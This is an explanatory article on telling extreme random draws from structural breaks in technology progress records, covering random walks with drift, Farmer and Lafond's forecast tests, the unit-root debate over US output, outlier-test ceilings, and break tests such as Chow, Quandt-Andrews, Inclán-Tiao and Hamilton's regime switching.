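# Extreme draws or structural breaks: how to read large jumps in technology progress series

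## What is the difference between an extreme draw and a structural break?

Technology forecasters work mostly from performance records, such as the yearly cost of a solar panel, the price of a transistor, or the best score any AI system has reached on a set of tests. Many of these records improve at a fairly steady percentage rate, with some irregularity, and occasionally one jumps. The jump can be an extreme draw, meaning an unusually large instance of the existing irregularity, or the first sign of a structural break, a lasting change in the average rate of improvement or in how erratic the improvement is. The old pattern resumes after an extreme draw but not after a break, so the two lead to different forecasts. The distinction comes from econometrics, the statistics of economic data, where economists have argued over it since the 1980s, mainly in the case of US national output.

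The made-up record below covers ten years. The first row of numbers gives each year's change in the natural logarithm of a performance score that started at 1, and the second gives the running total.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Log score | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 2.40 |

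Over the first nine years the changes average 0.20, or about 22% a year. The tenth is 0.60, as much progress as three average years. Somebody may have mis-scored the last test. Year ten may also have been a lucky year, of a kind too rare to have appeared in the previous nine. An invention may have given the technology a one-time push. The technology may now improve at 0.45 a year, with a little luck added in year ten. Or the average rate may be unchanged while the year-to-year variation has grown, in which case year eleven could easily bring a fall. All of these explanations can produce the same ten numbers, so telling them apart requires data from year eleven onward or an engineer's investigation of how the 0.60 came about.

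### Why logarithms, and what a random walk is

The raw score would exaggerate year ten. It rises from 1 to about 6 in the first nine years and from 6 to about 11 in the tenth, so on an ordinary axis the last year's gain looks about as large as the previous nine years' combined. On a log scale it is a third as large. When costs are falling, an ordinary axis exaggerates the early years instead. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), a study of 53 technologies, puts the cost of a watt of solar capacity at about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Halving the first price takes off $955 and halving the second takes off 41 cents, but they represent equal technical progress, and each is a step of 0.69 on a natural log scale. On that scale, steady percentage improvement is a straight line, and a big year is one with a big percentage change, whenever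 it happens.

Three quantities describe such a log series. The drift, μ, is its average yearly change. A shock, n, is one year's change minus the drift. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around the drift, or the typical size of a shock. In the first nine years of the made-up record, μ is 0.20 and K is about 0.14, so the shock in year ten is 0.40, nearly three times K. Real values vary widely. For transistor prices, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 (negative because costs fall) and a volatility of 0.24. For DNA sequencing, they estimate −0.84 and 0.83, so a bad shock of ordinary size could cancel a year's progress.

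Their model for all of these series is the random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

This year's log value is last year's value, plus the drift, plus a shock that nobody could have forecast. In the simplest version the shocks are independent of each other and all come from one bell curve. Writing the equation out from the start of the record gives

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

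and every shock there has ever been is still in the sum. Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, describe each shock as providing "a new base from which growth will occur".

The older way to model progress is to draw a fixed trend line and treat each year's distance from it as a passing error:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

This formula looks almost the same, but it includes only the current error and drops last year's. In the made-up example, a line rising 0.20 a year from zero reaches 2.00 in year ten, and the score is 0.40 above it, at 2.40. If the line is right, the best forecast for year eleven is 2.20, so the score should fall by 0.20. If the random walk is right, the best forecast is 2.60. The two forecasts stay 0.40 apart in later years, reaching 3.00 and 3.40 in year fifteen.

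It helps to see what the fixed line implies for the yearly changes. Subtracting one year's equation from the next gives

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + e(t) − e(t−1)

so each passing error enters the changes twice, once with a plus sign and a year later with a minus sign, and the two cancel. In a random walk the shock enters once and nothing cancels it. Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989), in *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, point out that this is the only difference between the two families of model: whether a shock today should alter the forecast for the infinitely distant future.

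A shock can also be partly permanent. Farmer and Lafond fit a version of the model in which the yearly change is μ + v(t) + θv(t−1), where v is a fresh shock and θ sets how much of it carries over into the next year's change. At θ = 0 this is the plain random walk, and at θ = −1 it is the fixed line. At θ = −0.5, half of each shock is permanent. When θ is positive, a fairly good year tends to follow a good one, and the final effect is larger than the original shock. They find good evidence of positive carry-over in technology costs, though estimates for single technologies range from one extreme to the other, as one would expect from records this short.

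The evidence favors the random walk for technology, though not conclusively. Most of the series have only 15 or 20 points, too few for the standard statistical tests to distinguish the two models, so Farmer and Lafond compared their forecasts instead. They chose past dates and used only the data up to each date to predict what came later. The random walk's forecasts were more accurate on average than the fixed line's, especially over short horizons.

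### Five readings of a jump

Suppose, then, that the walk is roughly right, and go back to the 0.60.

The jump may be a measurement error. If the true log score in year ten was 2.00 but somebody recorded 2.40, a correct reading in year eleven will bring a shock of −0.40, just like a passing error around a fixed line. Technology records offer many chances for such errors. Farmer and Lafond mention television sets, whose quality rose so much that sets from successive decades are hardly the same product, and a few series that track prices where the rest track costs. But if the people who keep the record change what they count, the error does not reverse, and the series steps up permanently even though the technology has not improved.

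The jump in year ten may be a tail draw, meaning that drift and volatility did not change and year ten happened to get a rare, large shock. How rare the shock is depends on the volatility, K, and the estimate of K depends on whether it includes year ten. Assuming that year ten belongs with the other years means including it, which makes the shock look less unusual. With all ten changes included, the estimated drift rises to 0.24 and the volatility to 0.18, and the shock shrinks from almost three standard deviations to two.

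Like an extreme draw, a one-off jump leaves a step of 0.40 that stays in the series, followed by the old drift and volatility. The one-off jump differs in having an identifiable cause outside the usual noise, such as a new material or a sudden change in funding. No statistic computed from the ten numbers can distinguish the two. A forecaster who accepts the outside cause will leave year ten out of the estimate of K, and will expect another such jump only if another such cause occurs.

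The remaining two readings are structural breaks. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) describes the usual formal model, in which a series passes through successive regimes and its parameters are constant within each one. The regression coefficients, the variance of the errors, or both can change from one regime to the next. In a drift break, μ changes, say from 0.20 to 0.45, so the shock in year ten was only 0.15. In a volatility break, μ stays at 0.20 while K rises, say from 0.14 to 0.40. The 0.60 is then an ordinary good year under the new regime, and similarly bad years can be expected.

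A structural break can happen without a jump. Byrne and Perman (2006), in *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks*, a survey of the economic literature, think it may often be more reasonable to treat a break as a change spread over several periods. If drift rose gradually from 0.20 to 0.30, shocks of 0.14 could obscure the change for years. A search that looks only at jumps will therefore miss some breaks, and a jump it finds may not be a break.

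### Why a higher level is not evidence of a break

If the made-up record continues for five more years, with a change of exactly 0.20 each year, the log score reaches 3.40 in year fifteen. The rate of progress is the same as before, but every point since year ten lies 0.40 above the old trend line, so on a chart the technology seems to have moved on to something new. In a random walk, every shock, large or small, shifts the level permanently, so one good year can leave later points above the old line. Their position is evidence against a measurement error that reverses, but it doesn't help to choose among the other four readings, because the level stays up under all of them.

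A drift break shows only in the average of the yearly changes, and only if the shift in that average lasts. A single jump can also raise the average. The yearly changes average 0.20 in years one to nine and 0.27 in years ten to fifteen, an apparent speed-up of one third. All of the increase comes from the jump in year ten, and without that year the later average is also 0.20.

The year after the jump is weak evidence too. One yearly change carries noise of 0.14, and the average of four carries about half that, so it would take a few years to distinguish a new drift of 0.45 from the old 0.20. Formal tests refine this comparison but still need several years of data. If technology shocks carry over in the way Farmer and Lafond found, year eleven should also be above average even if the drift hasn't changed. At θ = 0.25, a fresh shock of 0.40 in year ten adds 0.10 to the next year's change and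 nothing after that. Either a drift break or a single carried-over shock would therefore produce two good years in a row.

### The dispute over national output

Economists used to assume that output grew along a stable trend line and that recessions were temporary dips below it. Nelson and Plosser challenged this in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series* (1982). As Stock and Watson recount, they tested fourteen annual US series, with 60 to 100 years of data, for a "unit root". A series has a unit root when the coefficient on last year's value is exactly one, as in a random walk, and this makes shocks permanent. They could not reject a unit root in any series except the unemployment rate, so output, wages and prices all looked like accumulations of permanent shocks.

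Stock and Watson called forecasts that extend a fixed trend line "simple, intuitively appealing, and wrong". They extended the 1950s growth trend of US output per head to 1987, then did the same with the 1960s trend. The two forecasts were far from each other and from what happened, and their error bands did not fairly represent the uncertainty.

Perron (1989) replied in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*. He showed that the standard test cannot reject permanent shocks when a series follows a stable line with a single break, because the series never returns to any one straight line. More data of the same kind does not fix this. Perron then allowed for one break at a date he chose from history. For the Nelson–Plosser series, he used a sudden drop in level at the crash of 1929. For quarterly postwar output, he used a change of slope at the oil price shock of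 1973. With the break included, he could reject the unit root for 11 of the 14 series and for postwar output. On his account, ordinary shocks fade, and only those of 1929 and 1973 had lasting effects.

If Nelson and Plosser were right, a recession should lower the forecast of output decades ahead, whereas if Perron was right, an ordinary recession should not. The disagreement also matters for the theory of recessions. Permanent shocks suggest that the forces behind long-run growth also drive the business cycle, which makes it hard to treat growth policy and stabilisation policy as separate subjects. Nelson and Plosser could treat 1929 as a terrible draw from the same process that produced every other year, while Perron treated it as an event from outside that process.

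Perron acknowledged that this last step was a premise. He wrote that his conclusion holds if one is ready to treat the two events as exogenous, that is, as something other than draws from an unchanging process. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, and Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses*, disputed this premise. A test will find breaks too easily if it ignores the fact that the break date was picked after seeing the data. The results on a single data set proved very sensitive to how the breaks were chosen. By Byrne and Perman's count, Nelson and Plosser found permanent shocks in 13 series, and Perron found them in only 3 of those 13. Zivot and Andrews, who estimated the break date from the data, found them in 10, and Lumsdaine and Papell,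 who allowed two breaks, found them in 8.

Some economists concluded that we can't tell whether shocks to output are permanent or temporary. Christiano and Eichenbaum subtitled their paper "Do we know, and do we care?", and its full abstract reads "No, and maybe not." They found that shocks to postwar output looked permanent under one plausible statistical model and temporary under another that was only slightly more elaborate. Diebold and Senhadji (1996) thought this conclusion too pessimistic and argued in *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again* that tests over long spans of data can be informative.

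Technology records usually do not cover a long span. Farmer and Lafond see several clear structural breaks in their data but do not model them. They treat the breaks as forecast error, arguing that they are not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts. This is sensible when forecasting fifty technologies at once, but it is much less helpful for deciding whether a particular jump in one series is a structural break.

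## How large a jump can stable noise produce?

A random walk with constant drift and volatility occasionally produces a very good year. How good and how frequent we should expect such years to be depends on the volatility, K, and on how precisely we know K. Farmer and Lafond estimated K for dozens of technologies and then tested whether forecast errors were as large as the random walk implies. Their results give a standard for judging a single jump.

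### How far past forecasts missed

They began with 66 cost series, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database whose compilers took whatever records they could find. They found no improvement significant at the 10% level in 13 of these, including crude oil, refined cane sugar and nuclear electricity, so they dropped them. Of the 53 they kept, 39 are chemicals or metals. The results therefore describe technologies that improved over the whole record, and they depend heavily on one industry.

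For each past year, they estimated the drift and volatility from only the previous six years of data, or five yearly changes, and used the drift to forecast every later year in the record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 that were for no more than 20 years ahead. They admit that five changes is very few, but a short window leaves more years to forecast.

Write m for the number of changes in the window, τ for the number of years ahead, and μ̂ for the estimated drift. The error of a forecast made in year t is then

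error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t+1) + n(t+2) + … + n(t+τ)

The first term arises because the estimated drift is a little wrong, and wrong by the same amount every year, so its effect grows in proportion to τ. The other terms are the new shocks. An average of m independent changes has variance K²/m, which the factor τ turns into K²τ²/m, and τ independent shocks have a combined variance of K²τ. Adding the two gives the expected squared error:

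K²(τ + τ²/m)

With m = 5, the bracket is 1.2 one year ahead. Five years ahead it is 10, with the shocks and the error in the estimated drift contributing 5 each. Twenty years ahead it is 100, of which 80 comes from the drift error.

A 10% error is large for milk but small for memory chips, so the raw errors are not comparable. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated K of its series and by the square root of the bracket. If the random walk model is right, the scaled errors for milk and memory chips, at one year and at twenty, should all follow a Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve with fatter tails. The tails are fatter because K is only an estimate. Five unusually quiet years give a K that is too small, and dividing by it makes an ordinary error the next year look enormous.

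The errors grew with τ about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as those predicted under independent shocks. A positive θ, the carry-over parameter, makes the predicted errors larger, but Farmer and Lafond's two estimates of it disagree. The value that best matched the size of the observed errors was 0.63, while the average of the estimates for single technologies was 0.25. That average is weighted by the number of forecasts for each technology and leaves out eight series with suspect values.

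Because the forecasts overlap, their errors are not independent, so an ordinary significance test would be misleading. Farmer and Lafond therefore simulated 10,000 artificial copies of the whole data set and made the same forecasts on each. With θ at 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the copies deviated from the predicted t distribution at least as much as the real data did, depending on the measure of distance, so the test did not reject the model. With θ at 0.25, the share was about 1% or less, and a model with independent shocks fit even worse.

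The value 0.63 was chosen to match the observed errors, so it reflects anything that made those errors large, including any structural breaks, which the model leaves out. The fitted model may therefore count some breaks as stable noise, and if so, it overstates the chance of a large jump without a break.

Varying the window length partly tests whether drift and volatility are stable. Longer windows should give smaller forecast errors if both are stable, but not if they shift often, because older data would then be misleading. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 changes to 16, the errors shrank roughly as stable parameters would imply. The pattern continued up to 35 changes, although only five technologies had records that long. Breaks were evidently not common enough to make old data useless on average, but a single series could still contain one.

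Later researchers have kept the method. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, applied it to 51 technologies, predicting cost from cumulative production as well as from time. The two kinds of forecast did about equally well. For solar modules, allowing for production growth lowered the unexplained volatility only from 0.153 to 0.145, so a production boom would explain little of an unusual solar year. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used forecasting methods with a similar backtesting record. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares its forecasts with 500 simulated random walks and finds no significant difference from an ideal model.

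### A 42% fall in the price of solar modules

Farmer and Lafond's data for solar modules cover 33 yearly changes in log price, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility, K, of 0.15. In an average year, the price falls by about 10%. If the log price falls by 0.55 next year, the price drops by 42%. The drift accounts for 0.10 of the fall in log price, and the remaining 0.45 is a shock of 3K.

If K is 0.15 and the shocks follow a bell curve, the chance of a shock at least this large in the good direction is about 0.1%. But 0.15 and the drift are both estimates. Allowing for this means dividing 3, the shock's size in standard deviations, by √(1 + 1/m), the formula above with τ = 1, and looking up the result in the t distribution.

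| Where μ and K come from | Chance of a shock this large or larger | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.13% | 1 in 740 |
| 33 past changes | 0.3% | 1 in 340 |
| 5 past changes | 2.6% | 1 in 38 |

The price fall and the estimated volatility are the same in every row. With only five past changes, the fall is about twenty times as likely as it would be if K were certain, because those five years may have been less volatile than usual.

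Correlation between shocks hardly changes the odds of a one-year jump, because K already measures the total spread of the yearly changes, but it matters more when the jump takes longer. If the extra 0.45 arrives over two years, the chance based on the 33 past changes is about 2.4% with independent shocks and about 4.8% with θ = 0.63.

People often express a jump in years of progress, meaning its size divided by the yearly rate that preceded it. The solar fall equals 0.55/0.10, or 5.5 years of progress. How strongly a jump of that size suggests that something has changed depends on how noisy the technology is compared with its drift. The next table gives the same ratio for a three-K year in five technologies, using the estimates of Lafond and colleagues. Their solar series is longer, at 41 years, and has a slightly faster drift.

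| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Price fall in a three-K year | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.498 | 0.240 | 70% | 2.4 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | −0.446 | 0.383 | 80% | 3.6 |
| Wind turbines | −0.038 | 0.047 | 16% | 4.7 |
| Solar modules | −0.121 | 0.153 | 44% | 4.8 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.022 | 0.080 | 23% | 12 |

A 23% fall in the price of aluminium in one year would equal twelve years of progress at its usual rate. It would be no rarer than a 70% fall in the price of transistors, which would equal less than two and a half years of progress. Slow technologies can produce such large multiples because their drift is so small. Across their 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility (K) rises with the speed of improvement, roughly as 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate, though they know of no prior reason to expect this. For a technology on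 that line with a drift of 10% a year, a year in which progress exceeds the drift by three K is worth about four years of progress.

### How many chances did the noise have?

The one-in-740 chance applies to a year chosen in advance. Usually, people single out a year afterward because its jump was large.

The 53 series contain 949 yearly changes. Even if drift and volatility never changed and every K were known exactly, a thousand changes should include one or two shocks of at least three K in the good direction. The chance of at least one among the 949 is about 72%. Anyone who searches the collection for its largest improvement will therefore probably find a three-K jump, so finding one is not by itself a reason to suspect a break.

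The search is less reliable when K is estimated from short windows. With windows of five changes, the same data allow 684 forecasts one year ahead. Each has a 2.6% chance of being followed by a good shock of at least three times the estimated K, so we would expect about 18 such shocks.

The usual correction is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of changes searched. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across all 949 changes at 5% allows each change about 0.005%, which raises the threshold from three K to 3.9 K. Solar module prices would have to halve in a year to reach it. If the search covers only solar's 33 past changes and the new one, a three-K shock just meets the 5% limit when K is known exactly, since 34 times 0.13% is about 4.4%. It misses the limit when K is estimated from the 33 past changes, because the corrected chance rises to about 10%.

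How many changes to count is partly a matter of judgement. An analyst who has followed solar prices for years can reasonably count only the changes in solar prices. Someone who started looking at solar because of the jump should also count changes in other technologies where a jump might have drawn their attention.

*Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a standard test that includes this correction. The test can be applied to the ten-year record made up earlier, in which nine changes averaging 0.20 are followed by one of 0.60. If someone had picked year ten in advance, the chance of a change this large would be about 1.2%. The chance that the largest of ten changes would be this large is about 12%, which most statisticians would not call unusual.

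All of these odds assume bell-curve shocks. Noise with heavier tails produces more very large shocks for the same volatility, which would favour the tail-draw reading. If the shocks followed a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same K, the chance of a three-K shock would be 0.7%, five times the bell-curve figure, and the chance of a five-K shock would rise from one in 3.5 million to about one in 600. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails. In their simulations, heavy-tailed shocks increased forecast errors mostly at short horizons, while the excess errors in the real data continued at long ones. This is weaker evidence about single years, though, because heavy tails would show at short horizons. Even with θ at 0.63, the real errors one and two years ahead were somewhat larger than predicted, though still within the margin of error. It seems safest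 to treat the bell-curve odds for shocks of four or five K as too low.

### Why the jump should not help to set K

So far, K has come from years other than the suspicious one. It is easy to include that year by calculating the mean and standard deviation from the whole record, then measuring how many standard deviations the jump is from the mean. The jump then inflates the estimates, as year ten did in the made-up record. In a short record, this limits how many standard deviations from the mean the jump can be, however large it is.

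To find the ceiling, take n changes, of which one is J and all the others are zero. The mean is J/n, so the jump stands J(n − 1)/n above it. The standard deviation, with the usual division by n − 1, works out at J/√n. Dividing the first by the second gives

(n − 1)/√n

and J has cancelled out. A jump of a million scores the same as a jump of one. Any variation among the other changes only lowers the score, so this is the highest that any change can reach. It is 1.79 for five changes and 2.85 for ten. No change can score three until the record has at least eleven of them.

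NIST's example comes close to the limit. Seven of its eight measurements of a uranium isotope are between 199 and 203, and the eighth is 245.57. Using the mean and standard deviation of the other seven, the eighth is about 37 standard deviations from the mean. When all eight are included in the calculation, it is 2.4687 standard deviations away, just under the ceiling of 2.475. An ordinary bell-curve table would put the chance of that at roughly one in 150. Grubbs' test correctly rejects the measurement because its threshold, 2.032 for eight readings, accounts for the ceiling. Estimating the mean and K from the other years and using the t distribution, as in the solar example, always gives the same result as Grubbs' test when both correct for the number of changes.

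The ceiling can mislead people even when they have plenty of data. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (Chamness and Traylor, 2016) describes a study of 600,000 computer disks in groups of 14, which scored each disk by how far its usage was from its group's average. No score exceeded 3.474. The team that supplied the data attributed this limit to physical constraints on the disks, but it is 13/√14, the highest score possible in a group of 14. Collecting more groups of the same size could not have raised it.

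Several large changes can hide one another even better. Chamness and Traylor show that with k equally extreme values among n, the ceiling falls to √((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk)). For ten changes, it drops from 2.85 with one jump to 1.90 with two. Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936), in *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools*, had already shown that a rejection rule that wrongly discards one observation in every ten samples can never reject two observations in a sample smaller than 11, or three in a sample smaller than 22. If the two most extreme observations lie close together, the rule may reject neither.

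Outlier tests work well for a tail draw, which is normally one odd year. A drift or volatility break tends to produce several large changes, and each raises the estimated K against which the test judges the rest. On a short record, an outlier test can therefore miss a break that has already lasted two or three years.

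## How can one test whether the drift or the volatility has changed?

A lasting change in drift or volatility affects many years, so tests for it compare one stretch of a record with another. To show how they work, the table below continues the made-up ten-year record in three ways. In all three, years one to nine are as before, with an average change of 0.20 and a volatility of 0.14, and year ten has the same jump of 0.60.

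| Year | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast record | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Erratic record | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| One-off record | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

In the fast record, the drift changes. In the erratic record, the drift stays at 0.20, but the volatility rises from 0.14 to 0.42. In the one-off record, only year ten differs.

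### When the date is known in advance

Gregory Chow's test, from 1960, is for an analyst who had a date in mind before looking at the data. It begins by fitting a single average to all the yearly changes and adding up the squared distances from it. Call that total S₁. Then it fits one average before the date and another after it, and adds up the squared distances again, giving S₂. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether the improvement is larger than noise would give. With n yearly changes, the test statistic is

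F = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₂/(n − 2))

For the fast record, the single average is 0.30 and S₁ is 0.445. Using separate averages of 0.20 and 0.45 reduces this total to 0.220, so F = 0.225/(0.220/13) = 13.3. If the drift were constant and the shocks followed a bell curve, F would exceed 4.67 one time in twenty and 13.3 about three times in a thousand. The one-off record gives an F of 0.7 because the jump is averaged with five ordinary years. The erratic record gives zero because its average is 0.20 both before and after the split.

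The formula assumes that the volatility is the same before and after the suspected break. If the later stretch is shorter and noisier, a pooled estimate understates its noise, and F will produce false alarms. In the lectures *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) therefore prefers a variant called the Wald test, which can estimate the noise separately on each side.

### When the date comes from the data

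When no break date has been specified in advance, the analyst can calculate the statistic for every possible date and keep the largest, as Richard Quandt proposed in 1960. In the fast record, ten dates leave at least three changes on each side. Their F values range from 0.5 to 13.3, and the second largest is 5.4.

Testing for a change at an unknown date requires a higher threshold, as does searching for the largest jump. Donald Andrews supplied the first general theory for such tests in 1993. His recalculated table in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives the critical values below for a test of one parameter, such as the drift, at the 5% level.

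| Dates searched | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The midpoint only | 3.79 |
| The middle 70% of the record | 8.68 |
| The middle 90% of the record | 9.71 |

For a date fixed in advance, a statistic of 8.68 or more would occur by chance about once in 310 tests. Searching the middle 70% of dates therefore raises the chance of a false positive about as much as running sixteen independent tests. A long record has far more than sixteen dates, but neighbouring dates split the data almost identically and so give nearly the same F.

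The fast record's test statistic of 13.3 exceeds the threshold of 8.68, but such thresholds hold for long records, and this one has only fifteen changes. The cruder correction used for single jumps is valid for records of any length. It multiplies the 0.3% chance by the ten dates searched, which gives 3%, still below 5%.

The long-record thresholds can mislead even with two hundred observations. Hansen tested a forecasting equation for US GDP with seven coefficients, on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, and under Andrews's theory a value at least that high has a 0.8% chance of occurring if there is no break. Hansen then ran a bootstrap, a simulation built from the data. He kept the real explanatory variables and generated at least a thousand artificial outcome series with no break, using shocks about as large as the real ones in each quarter. The largest statistic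 was at least as high as the real one in 10.6% of the simulations, so the evidence for a break was no longer statistically significant. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, trace this kind of failure to explanatory variables that change slowly and noise whose size varies over time, and they also recommend a bootstrap.

The best estimate of the break date is the date that minimizes S₂, but it can be very imprecise. For the GDP equation, Hansen's estimate was the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval of 1979 to 1982. Elliott and Müller designed another method because the standard intervals are too narrow for small breaks. Its interval ran from 1981 to 2011 and did not contain the estimate.

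### Several breaks, and the price of each one

A search for one break can miss a drift that rises and later falls back, because the periods before and after any single date then look much alike. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in 1998. Ditzen, Karavias and Westerlund (2021), in *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data*, describe how to use it step by step. The analyst first tests for one break against none. If the test finds one, the analyst splits the record at the estimated date and tests each part, repeating this until no part shows another break.

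Casini and Perron point out that this procedure sometimes stops too early. The obvious case is a rise followed by an equal fall. They suggest first testing for any number of breaks up to a maximum, usually five, and starting the sequence from at least one break if that test finds any. The calculation is manageable because fifteen changes contain only 120 possible stretches of consecutive years. A computer can fit each stretch once and then look for the best combination.

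Another approach is to charge each model for its complexity. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is

BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n

where S is the sum of squared distances, p is the number of quantities the model estimates, and the lowest score wins. In the fast record, adding a break reduces the first term by 15 × ln(0.445/0.220), or 10.6. The break adds a second average and a date, which cost 2 × ln 15, or 5.4, so BIC also favours a break. Whether to charge for the date is a convention, and some software does not. Casini and Perron report simulations in which the sequential tests estimated the number of breaks better than such criteria did.

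Many analysts apply the same methods to a broken line drawn through the log levels, where a change in drift is a change in slope. Searching for slope changes one at a time can put a break at the wrong date, even in data without noise. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) gives an example in which the slope changes at times 400 and 600, but a search for one break puts it at 500. When the breaks are in an average instead, a one-break search finds one of the true dates if the record is long enough.

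### Testing the volatility

A test for a change in volatility looks for a change in the average of the squared shocks, which is K². The simplest version uses the search described above. Hansen calculated the shocks around his GDP equation, squared them and searched for a break in their average. The statistic was 15.96, above the 1% threshold of 12.16, and this time the result was also significant under the bootstrap. The evidence for a change in volatility was therefore clear, while the evidence for a change in the equation's coefficients had been doubtful. The variance of the shocks had fallen from 14.8 to 4.9 around 1983, a decline that economists call the Great Moderation.

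Carla Inclán and George Tiao proposed a test in 1994 that follows the running total of the squares. With T shocks, it calculates for each year k

D(k) = [n(1)² + … + n(k)²] / [n(1)² + … + n(T)²] − k/T

which is the share of all squared shocks that had occurred by year k, minus the share of years that had passed. If the volatility is constant, the two shares rise together and D(k) stays near zero. The statistic is √(T/2) times the largest distance from zero, and its 5% threshold for long records is 1.36.

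In the erratic record, the first nine years make up 60% of the period but contain only 14% of the squared shocks. D(9) is therefore −0.46 and the statistic is 1.25, just short of the threshold. The running total has fewer chances to stray in such a short record, so a fair threshold would be somewhat lower. The result is therefore borderline, even though the volatility has tripled. An analyst who had named year ten in advance could have compared the variances on either side. They differ by a factor of 9.5, which would happen by chance less than 0.5% of the time if the shocks followed a bell curve.

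Volatility tests depend more than drift tests do on the noise following a bell curve. A single shock of five K adds as much to the running total as 25 typical years, so heavy-tailed noise can look like a change in volatility. Roy, Podder and Deb (2024), in *Nonparametric method of structural break detection in stochastic time series regression model*, offer a test for breaks in mean or variance that does not assume a particular distribution. It did well in simulations with heavy tails, but its guarantees are for large samples, and most technology records are short.

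The order of testing also matters. If the analyst misses a drift break, the shocks after it look too large, and a missed volatility break distorts the drift test. Casini and Perron describe later methods that test for one kind of change while allowing for the other.

### Regimes that can return

The tests so far assume a single break. James Hamilton's 1989 regime-switching model instead lets the series move back and forth between a few states, each with its own drift and, optionally, its own volatility. He applied it to US output, with states corresponding roughly to expansion and recession. Analysts cannot observe the state directly, so the model estimates the probability of each state and updates it every period.

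To see how, take a slow state with a drift of 0.20 and a fast one with a drift of 0.45. Both have a volatility of 0.14, and there is a 5% chance each year of leaving whichever state the series is in. Write P for the probability, after last year's data, that the series is in the fast state. The update has two steps:

1. Allow for a switch. Before the new change arrives, the probability of the fast state is 0.95P + 0.05(1 − P).
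2. Weigh the new change. Multiply the odds of the fast state by the likelihood of the change in that state divided by its likelihood in the slow one.

If we start from even odds and apply these steps to the made-up record, the probability of the fast state is 0.4% after year nine. Allowing for a switch raises it to 5.4%. The change of 0.60 in year ten is about 33 times as likely in the fast state as in the slow one, so the odds rise from 0.057 to 1.9 and the probability rises to 66%. A change of 0.20 in year eleven would lower it to 27%, and a change of 0.45 would raise it to 90%.

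The 66% depends heavily on the assumed chance of switching. If that chance is 1% a year rather than 5%, the same ten changes give the fast state a probability of only 27%. Hamilton's method estimates the switching rates along with the drifts and volatilities, which works when a series has switched many times. A technology record with one possible switch provides almost no information about how often switches happen, so the analyst has to assume the rate.

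Later data can also overturn the probabilities. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, followed the published updates of a regime-switching model of US productivity by James Kahn and Robert Rich. In September 2006, the model's estimated probability that productivity had been in its low-growth state in early 2006 was well under 10%. By December 2008, the estimate for that quarter was well over 95%, and fifteen months later it was below 60%.

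### False breaks in the levels of a random walk

For a random walk, fitting a broken line to the log levels is a badly wrong way to look for a change in drift, although it is the most natural one. The fit treats each year's distance from the line as a separate error, so when one good year lifts all the later points, it counts each of them as independent evidence of a change.

If one fits a straight line to m points of a random walk, the usual formula gives, on average, a variance for the slope of about 0.8K²/m². The true variance is about 1.2K²/m, which is 1.5m times as large. With twenty points, the reported standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. A test that compares the slopes of two such stretches, and should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, will raise one roughly 70% of the time, even when the date of the break is fixed in advance rather than found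 by searching. Collecting more data increases the error, because the factor grows with m.

Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995), in *Spurious Break*, showed that when a series has permanent shocks and no break, the standard estimate tends to put a false break near the middle. Bai (1998) proved this mathematically in *A Note on Spurious Break*. Using BIC to choose the number of breaks does not help, because according to Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996), in *Spurious number of breaks*, it finds many breaks in such a series. They suggest that a person looking at the graph would too.

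The easiest remedy is to test the yearly changes, as the examples above do. In a random walk with independent shocks, the changes satisfy the assumptions of the Chow and Quandt tests. If the series instead follows a fixed line, the errors around the line largely cancel when the changes are averaged, so the average change varies less than the tests assume. The tests then miss some breaks but raise fewer false alarms. Missing a break is the safer mistake when deciding whether to announce a new era.

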